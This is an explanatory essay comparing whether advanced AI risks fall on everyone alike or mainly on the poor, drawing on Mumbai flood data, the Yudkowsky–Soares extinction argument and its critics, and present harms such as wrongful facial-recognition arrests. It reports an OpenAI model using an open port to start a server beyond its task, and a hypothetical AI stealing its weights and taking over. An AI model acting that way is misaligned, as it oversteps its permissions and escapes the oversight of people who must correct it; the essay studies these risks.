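# Whether the risks of advanced AI fall on everyone or mainly on the already disadvantaged

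## What makes a risk shared or unequal

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most tasks, including systems that companies expect to build but have not built yet. Some people who worry about its dangers think the worst outcomes would hurt everyone, while others expect the harm to fall mainly on people who already have little money or political power.

Both camps use the word "risk" to cover several things that can vary separately. Researchers who study floods, storms and droughts distinguish them, and their terms apply fairly well to AI. The hazard is the harmful event or process itself, such as a pathogen, a flood or a cyberattack. Exposure is whether a person or their livelihood lies in its path. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms someone who is exposed, and recovery is how far and how fast that person regains what they lost.

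In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) warned authors at the UN's climate panel against writing "flood risk" when they mean only how often and how severely it floods. Floods can become more frequent while the risk falls, for instance if people move to higher ground or build better houses.

Sources use the terms for risk differently, and "vulnerability" causes the most confusion. The UN definitions collected in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* separate vulnerability from exposure. The European Union's adaptation site, Climate-ADAPT, includes a lack of capacity to cope in vulnerability, which makes it hard to treat recovery separately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who is most vulnerable to AI risks, defining vulnerability as exposure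 and sensitivity together. The experts ranked AI users and the general public as most vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power and data as least. Because the definition combines exposure and sensitivity, the ranking doesn't show whether the public is more often exposed or more easily harmed. It also groups people by role rather than income, so it leaves open whether poor members of the public would fare worse than rich ones.

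### One flood, two households

The hazard in Mumbai's 2005 flood was rain, which fell on rich and poor alike. On July 26, the city's suburbs received 944 millimeters in 24 hours, more than two-fifths of what the city normally gets in a whole monsoon season. *The Exposure, Vulnerability, and Ability to Respond of Poor Households* (Patankar 2015) reports that the water covered the airport and about 200 kilometers of road, stranded around 2 million people in transit and stood for hours in the homes of another 2.5 million. More than 1,000 people died, according to *Billion-dollar Rain*, a study of Indian floods by the reinsurer Swiss Re.

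Exposure to flooding in Mumbai is unequal. In *Unbreakable*, a World Bank study of disasters and poverty, Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017) estimated that households earning under 5,000 rupees a month were 71 percent more likely to be flooded than the average household. Many of the city's slums stand on roadsides and low ground. When Patankar surveyed 200 households in flood-prone districts in 2014, the poorest most often said they stayed because of their social networks and their unease about moving somewhere new, followed closely by lack of money.

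Vulnerability also makes a risk unequal. An earlier survey of 1,168 households in six flooded districts recorded what the 2005 flood cost them in lost income, ruined belongings and repairs. Households with incomes under 60,000 rupees a year lost about 46,000 rupees on average, or 85 percent of their annual income. Those with more than 540,000 rupees a year lost more money, about 88,000 rupees, but only 19 percent of their income. The 19 percent figure is uncertain because the top group had only ten households. Larger groups in between give better evidence of the pattern, with 806 households with incomes around 120,000 rupees losing 52 percent and 124 households with incomes around 270,000 losing 31 percent. Patankar's own tabulation of the survey gives a smaller loss for the poorest, a little over six months' income, compared with about two months' for the best off.

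Floods hurt poor families in Mumbai more than richer people partly because poor families put their money into their houses and appliances, which water ruins. Richer people can keep savings in a bank, safe from floods.

The government offered each household at most 5,000 rupees in recovery relief, an amount set by a 1983 standing order, and fewer than half of the surveyed households reported getting any. The full payment covered 13.5 percent of the average loss in the poorest group and about 7 percent in the richest. But poor families were larger, so the payment came to about 1,000 rupees per person for them, compared with 1,250 in the other groups.

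The rest had to come from savings, loans or insurance. In the 2014 survey, only 15 percent of households deposited money in the bank every month. Swiss Re put insurance claims from the flood at about $500 million, but Patankar found that the poor had no insurance. An OECD analysis estimated that the city's marginalized residents lost around $250 million, which was a large shock to them even though it was a small part of the total.

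### Absolute and proportional loss

Whether the Mumbai flood hit the rich or the poor harder depends on how loss is measured. The rich lost more money (absolute loss), but the poor lost a far larger share of their income or wealth (proportional loss). The choice of measure can affect who gets protected. Hallegatte and colleagues imagine two flood defenses that cost the same, one preventing $10 million of damage a year in a wealthy district and the other preventing $5 million in poorer areas. An official who counts only dollars would build the first, even if the second would spare people more hardship.

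To compare hardship directly, they convert money into well-being with a standard economic formula in which an extra rupee matters less the more a person already consumes. The rate at which it matters less is a value judgment, as they acknowledge. They set it at 1.5, which means that the worth of an extra rupee falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power 1.5. If one person consumes nine times as much as another, the loss of a single rupee weighs 27 times as heavily on the poorer of the two. Recovery enters through a term that they call socioeconomic resilience, the ratio of asset losses to well-being losses:

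risk to well-being = (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) ÷ socioeconomic resilience

For Mumbai in 2005 they estimate 35 billion rupees of lost assets and well-being losses equivalent to 60 billion, a resilience of 57 percent.

The same gap appears well beyond one city. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) estimated for 132 countries that the poorest fifth within each country bears 9 percent of asset losses and 33 percent of well-being losses. The 2017 study had put those shares at 11 and 47 percent. The size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on data and method, but in both estimates the poorest fifth bears a much larger share of well-being losses than of asset losses. In Europe and Central Asia, the World Bank (2021) found that middle-income households may lose about eight times more in assets than the poorest do, while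 their loss of well-being is almost four times smaller.

All of these comparisons are between rich and poor people in the same country. A risk can be fairly even within countries but very uneven between them, or the reverse. Senegal and Germany have about the same resilience in Hallegatte and colleagues' model, partly because poor Senegalese are less exposed to floods than their better-off neighbors and live in similar buildings. In both countries, $100 of damage does as much harm as a loss of about $130 spread over the whole population. But $130 is more than 40 days of average income in Senegal and little more than one day's in Germany. Middelanis and colleagues estimate that low-income countries also take 56 percent longer to recover than high-income ones. In Mumbai, a household needed only about $9,000 a year to count as "rich", at the exchange rate Patankar uses, and a household with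 that income would have been poor in New York.

### Four meanings of "everyone is at risk"

Suppose each person has some chance *p* of being harmed and would suffer a loss *L* if harmed. Someone who calls a danger universal, as the sociologist Ulrich Beck did when he called smog democratic, might mean any of the following.

1. Everyone could be harmed: nobody's *p* is zero.
2. Everyone has the same chance of harm: *p* is equal for all.
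3. Everyone would lose as much: *L* is equal for all, whether in absolute or in proportional terms.
4. No one can buy protection: neither *p* nor *L* falls with money or influence.

Everyone in Mumbai, or nearly everyone, was at some risk from flooding, since a flood that shuts the airport and the railways can catch a banker on the way home. But the chances were unequal, because people with more money could live on drier ground. They could also buy insurance. Losses were unequal too, and whether rich or poor people lost more depended on whether losses were measured in money or relative to what each person had.

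Across 69 countries, Hallegatte and colleagues found that poor people were on average no more likely than others to live in areas that a once-in-ten-years flood would reach. They were 50 percent more likely to live in such areas in Panama, Kenya and four other countries, and at least 20 percent less likely in Rwanda, Sudan, Moldova and Slovakia. Across all 69 countries, flood risk is close to being shared between rich and poor in the second meaning. It does not seem to be shared in the third, because the poor lost a larger share of what they had in all five local studies that compared losses, which came from Bangladesh, Honduras and Mumbai.

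A danger that no one can be protected from does not necessarily threaten everyone. Money cannot save a person who inherits an incurable disease, but most people have no chance of getting it. Everyone might face the same chance of catching a new virus until a vaccine goes on sale at a price that only some can pay. Equal chances, which philosophers call ex ante equality, do not guarantee equal outcomes, or ex post equality.

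### Who counts as disadvantaged

The figures above mostly concern income because surveys can measure it. Disadvantage also covers race, caste, disability, age, citizenship and political voice, which can affect people before, during or after a disaster. Caste or race may decide which part of a city a family can live in, and so how exposed it is to hazards. A disability may make it harder to get out in time. Someone without citizenship may have no claim to public aid afterwards. Age matters because some losses are permanent. Ethiopian children who were under three at the height of the 1984 famine were less likely to finish primary school, and Hallegatte and colleagues cite a resulting income loss of 3 percent.

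Political voice affects who gets help. After a flood in Thailand, the richest quarter of people received 500 baht each in government support, while the poorest quarter received 200. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, almost 90 percent of the well-off sought government support, compared with only 6 percent of the very poor. Money and political voice usually go together, but a wealthy migrant may have no vote, and poor pensioners may belong to a voting bloc that no party wants to offend. A danger can therefore be worse for people with one kind of disadvantage but not for people with another.

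### Three kinds of AI outcome

The same terms apply to AI. If a bank's lending software wrongly rejects certain applicants, the software is the hazard. People who need a loan are exposed, those without savings are more vulnerable, and those who can pay a lawyer to contest the decision recover sooner. This is an everyday harm, the mildest of three kinds of outcome. Everyday harms, such as discrimination, fraud and leaks of private data, affect particular people or communities.

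The next kind is a catastrophe short of extinction, which kills or ruins very many people but leaves survivors. Writers set very different thresholds for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the minimum at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' experts used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy. An event could therefore meet the experts' threshold through financial loss alone, without killing anyone. Natural disasters destroy over three times that sum in an average year, by Hallegatte and colleagues' estimate.

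Extinction would kill everyone, whatever they own. Many writers use the broader term "existential risk", in which Grey and Segerie also include a dictatorship that can never be removed and the permanent loss of human control over the future. People would survive those outcomes, possibly on very unequal terms, so for the question of who gets hurt, they belong with the catastrophes.

Grey and Segerie sort the causes into three main routes, any of which could end in more than one kind of outcome:

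- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.
- Misalignment: an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, which can end in loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people cannot correct.
- Systemic harm: AI changes the economy or politics for the worse without any single system misbehaving, through mass unemployment, say, or through power concentration, where a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over others.

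Some people consider the risks of advanced AI shared because the worst outcomes would reach rich and poor alike, and wealth would protect no one. Others expect people who are already poor or have little political power to be more exposed to harm, more vulnerable to it and slower to recover. A third group expects AI to create new losers, including people whose skills, salaries or influence protect them today.

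## The case that advanced AI endangers everyone alike

People who think that AI threatens everyone alike usually have extinction in mind. Their best-known statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

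The sentence gives no probability and doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone. It doesn't mention rich and poor either, though extinction would by definition kill both. Pandemics and nuclear war, the risks it compares with AI, would affect people less equally, because people survive pandemics and could survive a nuclear war, and money may improve their chances. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing around the world, so a signatory could believe, without contradiction, that most AI harm falls on the disadvantaged.

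Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this case in detail in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Soares is its president. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the book became a New York Times bestseller and drew many negative reviews. The "it" of the title is superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Not all advanced AI would meet this definition. They also limit their claim to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

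### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can read what they wrote. A chatbot starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. An automated process compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts each weight to bring the two closer, and repeats this billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens this to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA. The finished model works, but its engineers can't tell from the weights how it will behave in a new situation.

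Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a system made this way will have goals. They use "want" loosely, so that a chess program wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and sets traps. They expect training to produce wants of this kind because a system that keeps trying succeeds more often than one that gives up. One of their examples is o1, an OpenAI model that had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The testers had failed to start one of the servers. Nobody had trained or asked o1 to start it, but instead of giving up, o1 found an open port, started the server and completed the task.

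But training rewards behavior, and very different goals can produce the same behavior. Evolution favored people who found energy-rich food, and it did this by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, a company that rewards an AI when people approve of its answers may get an AI that pursues something merely connected with approval. Given more power than it had in training, it might drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might pursue a goal as unrelated to human welfare as sucralose is to nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny share of the goals that could emerge would be good for people, and that no one knows how to train an AI to have those goals.

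They also think that a superintelligence would get its way. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, because computer chips switch so much faster than neurons fire, and it could copy itself in minutes. AI that does AI research could also build smarter AI, which could build smarter AI again, in what is called an intelligence explosion. They don't claim to know how such a system would win, just as a person who plays the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. For a system without a body, the first steps might be to pay people or hack into infrastructure. An AI account on X called Truth Terminal had already collected more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience when the book came out.

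The last step in the argument is that people die, even if the AI has nothing against them. Most people wish orangutans well, yet humans destroy their forests for the land. "We tend to die as a side effect," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) gives the example of an AI that collects all of the Sun's light for energy, which would freeze the Earth. The Sun has far more energy than Earth's plants and animals, but an indifferent AI could use both.

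### Why money would not help

If all of this is right, everyone faces the same chance of being killed by advanced AI, and no one can buy protection. The claim about protection is the surprising one, since money helps against almost every other danger.

Richer people in Mumbai could live on drier ground, but nobody could move somewhere safer if an AI covered the Earth with factories and data centers and warmed it with their waste heat. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* contrasts this with a nuclear explosion, which has a blast radius, and a pandemic, which antibodies can limit. The AI's industry would stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

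Defenses against a superintelligence would also work less well than defenses against floods. Engineers who know how high the water rises can build a higher wall, but a superintelligence could look for a way around whatever they build. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare the problem to computer security, where a defense has to hold in every odd case that a clever attacker might find.

People recover from ordinary disasters by relying on others whom the disaster missed. Insurers pay for damage in one city with premiums from others, and governments send relief from dry districts to flooded ones. After a worldwide takeover by AI, no one would be left unaffected to pay claims or send relief. Savings would lose their value too, because money is useful only while someone will accept it.

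Some technology optimists hope that the AI itself might accept payment. They also point out that the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky around the Sun. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect a gift of $77, and Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is likewise no reason to expect a superintelligence to spare Earth.

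The economic law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would spare people in order to trade with them. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labor and the other needs 50. If the more productive country makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, they need 25 and 45. The law assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading with its neighbor than by taking its land, and it didn't prevent horses from being slaughtered once people had cars. A superintelligence could probably make or take anything that a farmer or a billionaire offered, even though the billionaire has more to sell.

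Power might even be a disadvantage. Soares notes that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which would be a much more serious opponent to the first than they are. The first therefore has a reason to stop them early. Soares doesn't say which people it would deal with first, but the obvious candidates are those who control large data centers, AI companies, weapons or governments, not subsistence farmers. If a takeover killed people in stages, its early victims might be unusually rich and powerful.

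### What the critics dispute

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the website Lawfare, thinks it leaves three questions open. One is how hard it is to align an AI, or give it the goals its makers intend. The comparison with evolution may mislead, because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. AI could also help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus accepts that this is a real difficulty but finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to help and safe enough to use.

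Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past, for instance by guarding the weights better or having simpler AI systems monitor the powerful ones. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents that would oppose any one system taking charge. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to control those agents either, and that they might cooperate with one another and leave people out.

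Finally, Kraus doubts that the world would fail to respond as AI approached superintelligence. When the story opens, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity isn't good at reacting to shocks. They add that safety methods tested on weaker AI may fail on the first AI that could kill everyone, just as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

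*More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review of the book, focuses on this break between weak and dangerous AI. The book warns that humanity gets only one real try. But if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from many systems that are nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Collier thinks the book's argument needs a sudden jump in ability, which the book barely defends. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a jump, and the book's online supplement says that thresholds "don't matter all that much", as quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the review. Even with gradual progress, some AI has to be the first that could defeat humanity, and the safety methods might fail on it. But without a jump, it is hard to see why those methods would be almost certain to fail.

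Collier also objects to the claim that AI will have alien goals because companies grow it. Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Present-day models also learn from text that people wrote, which might make their motives less alien. A harsher review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This objection has some merit, because an AI that is better than humanity at achieving any goal would beat humanity by definition. It is uncertain whether anyone can build one.

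Other readers mainly object to the book's confidence. The reviewer who wrote *I enjoyed most of IABIED* has some sympathy for the claim when it is limited to today's techniques, but dislikes how often the authors drop that condition. The philosopher William MacAskill, in comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and would rather try many partial remedies than rely on a ban alone. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the authors' supplement, explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though the friend might just conceivably survive.

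These reviewers question whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but none of them claims that the rich would do better than the poor if it did. Another objection bears more directly on equality because it concerns whether an AI that took over would leave survivors.

### Would it spare anyone?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in reply to Soares's essay. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, mostly because keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend a larger share than that on things they hardly care about. So an AI with even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could spare them.

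Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of caring would be enough, but thinks it is as hard to produce as full caring. In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, he points out that even if a computer runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, someone still has to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is good if people must install the caring on purpose, but weaker if training produces a jumble of goals that no one chose, as the book maintains, because some of those goals might happen to involve people. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But it might then prefer to make an improved imitation, and the original humans would still die.

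In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people and have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction. Greenblatt adds that an AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans but keep people in a shelter. It might also spare some people during the takeover because it temporarily needed human allies.

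If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, some people would live and others would die, so the claim that everyone faces the same fate would be false. The AI would have a large part in deciding who lived. It might have no use for a rich person's money, but it could find the person's contacts useful, or see them as a reason to kill that person early. No one can confidently say whether the survivors would be richer or poorer than average.

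### Bunkers and remote places

Some rich people have prepared for disaster. The most elaborate bunker Bradley Garrett found while researching a book on the subject is the Survival Condo, in a former missile silo in Kansas. Its walls are up to 2.75 meters thick, and it has room for at most 75 people. AI Newspaper Today's *Why Are Tech Billionaires Building Doomsday Bunkers?* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and signed the 2023 statement, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he planned to fly to the investor Peter Thiel's property in New Zealand if there was a pandemic. Altman had also stockpiled guns, gold, antibiotics and water. Elon Musk has wanted a base on Mars partly so that some of human civilization would survive a third world war, according to InsideHook's *The Billionaires and Their Doomsday Bunkers*.

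These plans were for pandemics and wars, and they could work. A refuge is useful when the danger passes before supplies run out and leaves a habitable world behind. In an essay on an online forum, a writer who goes by A. Nobody writes that a billionaire can wait for the dust to settle after an asteroid strike and can avoid infection in a pandemic. A refuge might also help in some AI disasters. If terrorists used AI to make a virus, people who lived apart from others would be safer.

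Even against these dangers, a bunker owner still depends on other people. Someone has to repair the air filters and grow food once the stored food runs out, and the owner usually can't do either. After a collapse, the owner may also have nothing to pay the armed guards with, and they may turn on him.

People who already live without much outside help may be more likely to survive a catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chances of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. AISafety.info quotes a participant who said that the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. Large populations live in remote and harsh places where a nuclear or biological attack might not reach them, and an AI might not pursue people who posed no threat. Many of these people are poor, but they might outlive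 billionaires in bunkers that need spare parts.

AISafety.info accepts that remote communities might survive an attack by a superintelligence, but not that they would survive if it went on to remake the planet. That would kill them without the AI looking for them, and it would kill people in bunkers the same way. A base on Mars would not stay safer for long if the AI wanted the whole solar system. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty wrote that climate change offers no lifeboats for the rich, and the remark seems truer of this scenario. The argument depends on the AI gaining full control and caring nothing for people. If people stopped it partway, a refuge might still save those inside.

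### Equal deaths, unequal say

In an online forum discussion about why so few people worry about AI safety, one commenter thought that natural disasters affect everyone roughly equally, while AI harms fall overwhelmingly on the underprivileged, who have fewer means of raising the alarm. Every transformative technology the commenter could think of had hit people harder the lower their social position, and the commenter saw no reason why more powerful AI would be different. Others objected that a hostile AI wouldn't harm only the poor. One compared extinction or the collapse of civilization to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege "would not help you very much".

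Floods and other natural disasters are a poor example of equal harm because they take a larger share of what poor people have. Nuclear war is also a poor example, since many people would probably survive it, and those with a house in New Zealand might well have an advantage. But the two commenters disagreed less than they seemed to. The first conceded that the pattern might not hold for existential risk, and was mostly thinking of an AI whose goals were slightly wrong and which made existing harms worse. Such an AI could leave the rich comfortable. The history of earlier technologies is good evidence about that kind of AI, but little evidence about extinction, which no technology has yet caused.

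If Yudkowsky and Soares's premises hold, the rich and the poor would die alike, though a child would lose more years of life than a pensioner. The time before that could also be very unequal. Kraus expects that the path to superintelligence could include job losses, scams and new weapons. If everyone died later, that wouldn't even out any unequal suffering these had caused.

People don't have an equal say in whether to take the risk. AI Frontiers points out that leading figures in the industry have expressed concern about extinction while their companies keep racing to build more powerful systems. The owners of those companies would make a great deal of money if the AI turned out to be safe. Most other people can't vote on what the companies build, and no one has asked for their consent. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the race. Collier notes that it would bar anyone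 from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty's success would depend mainly on the few governments that have most of the chips and the companies. A country with no large data center would be in just as much danger but have very little influence over the outcome.

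## The case that AI risk falls hardest on the already disadvantaged

People who expect AI to hurt mainly the poor and the powerless make two arguments. The first is about systems that companies and governments already use, and its evidence comes from people those systems have harmed. The second is about advanced AI and depends on predictions about who will control it and whom it will serve. Writers often treat them as one argument, but a reader could accept either and reject the other.

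### Harm from systems in use today

Some of the clearest cases involve facial recognition, software that compares a face in a picture with a database and suggests whose it might be. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid among people police falsely arrested because of AI. All three are Black men. Police in New Jersey arrested Parks in 2019 over a theft at a hotel, although he was about 30 miles away at the time. He was jailed for ten days and spent about $5,000 on his defense before the case collapsed.

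A false match could happen to anyone whose picture is in the database, but it does more damage to people without savings or a secure job. They may be unable to hire a lawyer on the first day, and they may lose their job if they miss ten days of work.

Buolamwini calls the people AI systems harm "the excoded" and thinks no one is immune. In testimony to Congress, Buolamwini (2019) pointed out that even Americans who try to avoid AI may have to walk past a neighbor's camera or send a résumé to an employer whose software screens applicants. She also said that these systems often push marginalized communities further to the margins. Both can be true, just as the flood in Mumbai put almost everyone at some risk, but not equally.

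Similar complaints come from health care. In *AI Horizons*, a panel discussion, Buolamwini mentioned a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealthcare over a tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs say the tool is wrong on 90 percent of claims, and Buolamwini worries about patients leaving the hospital too soon. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) reports that medical researchers found GPT-4, a 2023 chatbot model, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender.

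These cases show that AI already harms people and that some of the victims belong to groups long treated unfairly. They don't show what share of the harm falls on those groups, because three arrests are too few to establish a rate, the 90 percent figure is an allegation, and a large insurer's patients aren't all poor.

### The dispute over "existential"

Critics who work on AI's present harms object to how others rank its dangers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four rejected the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, where they call the harms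 of "so-called AI" real and present and blame the people and corporations that deploy it. The harms they list, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, include worker exploitation, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they call the institute longtermist, meaning it gives great weight to the far future, and associate it with hopes of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

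Two months later Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity, and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said that Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs feel AI's present harms most acutely, and that she heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a fuller version of her argument from an interview with Slate, where she objects that waiting for a threat to the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else don't matter yet.

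Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, addressed the word "existential" in a London speech on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined a British government summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence and called for global action on them. She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. After each example, she asked whether that was not existential for the person or the family. She defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and the most vulnerable.

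Hinton uses "existential" to describe how many people could die, while Harris uses it to describe how much one person could lose. A false conviction, for example, can take away almost everything a person has without endangering the wider public. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word's meaning, and people who clarify what they mean by it may find that they agree about both dangers.

Harris's examples are also better evidence of how severe AI harm can be than of who suffers it. An abuser can fake photographs of a rich woman as easily as of a poor one. Disinformation, which Harris called existential for democracy, could harm voters of every income.

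Whittaker is right that a threat can be serious without reaching the privileged. But that doesn't make extinction mainly a worry for the privileged, because if AI killed everyone, most of the dead would not be rich. Whittaker's remark about Hinton concerns who raises the alarm, not who would die.

Whittaker also doubts that the danger exists. She told Fast Company that there is no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and that people can still unplug the servers. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't involve consciousness, though, and unplugging a server wouldn't help much if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

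### From present harm to later harm

If AI's present harms fall mainly on the disadvantaged, later harms that arise in the same way probably will too. If police forces bought better facial recognition and used it ten times as often, the people they arrested by mistake would probably resemble the people they arrest by mistake now. If a government handed all its welfare decisions to AI, the errors would fall on people who need welfare.

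Wrongful arrests would be much weaker evidence about a hazard that works differently. A wrongful arrest hurts a poor man more because he lacks money for a lawyer, but a lawyer would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. The harm from an engineered virus would depend on crowding, hospitals and vaccines, so earlier pandemics are a better guide to it than wrongful arrests.

Mitchell and others reply that the two kinds of harm may be connected. In *AI Horizons*, Mitchell calls it a misunderstanding to picture a future point at which everyone suddenly "gets blown up", because there are paths leading up to that point. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls such a path accumulative, unlike the sudden, decisive event that most accounts describe. On this view, smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock.

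If a catastrophe came about this way, today's victims would suffer first and for longest, and protecting them might help to prevent it. But the harms leading up to a society's collapse can fall unequally even if the collapse itself harms everyone. For example, a country whose poor had endured years of disinformation and unjust policing might lose its power grid in a week, and the people most dependent on the grid might live in its richest city.

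The case based on the harm AI does now needs a second argument to cover advanced AI. The best such arguments start from conditions that would already exist when advanced AI arrived, such as weak courts or a lack of official records.

### Highly capable AI in poorer countries

Poorer countries have several such conditions, according to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper uses "highly capable AI" to mean much the same as advanced AI, and said it might arrive within five to ten years. Its definition of the Global South includes more than 130 countries but not China or Singapore. It lists five weaknesses that many of these countries share: weak state institutions, economies that depend on exporting the products of cheap labor,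 recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that Western ones already overshadow.

In 2017 Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts in which no government took part. AI could make such wars deadlier by giving small groups weapons that steer and aim themselves. It could also make them more frequent, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers have less reason to hold back. Some experts doubt that armies and rebels in poor countries could get these weapons, because these groups lack the computing power and expertise. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign powers already arm the sides they favor. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of sending drones and other weapons to the warring factions in Sudan. Smugglers could also supply AI weapons, and prices will probably fall, as they did for drones.

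People who make this case also fear that AI could make dictatorships last longer. A dictator has always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may overthrow him. AI weapons would be less likely to do either if he could control them, and AI agents could watch his opponents day and night. Courts, privacy laws and civil society groups might stop him in countries with strong institutions, but many countries in the Global South lack privacy laws or don't enforce them, and their courts are often corrupt. Researchers have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

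The argument about trust is less convincing. A global survey found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, and Abungu and colleagues think this could make them easier to manipulate. They add that education helps people detect false claims and that people in the Global South have on average had less of it. But whether trust helps or harms people depends on how good the AI is. A villager who trusts an accurate medical chatbot will benefit more than one who ignores it.

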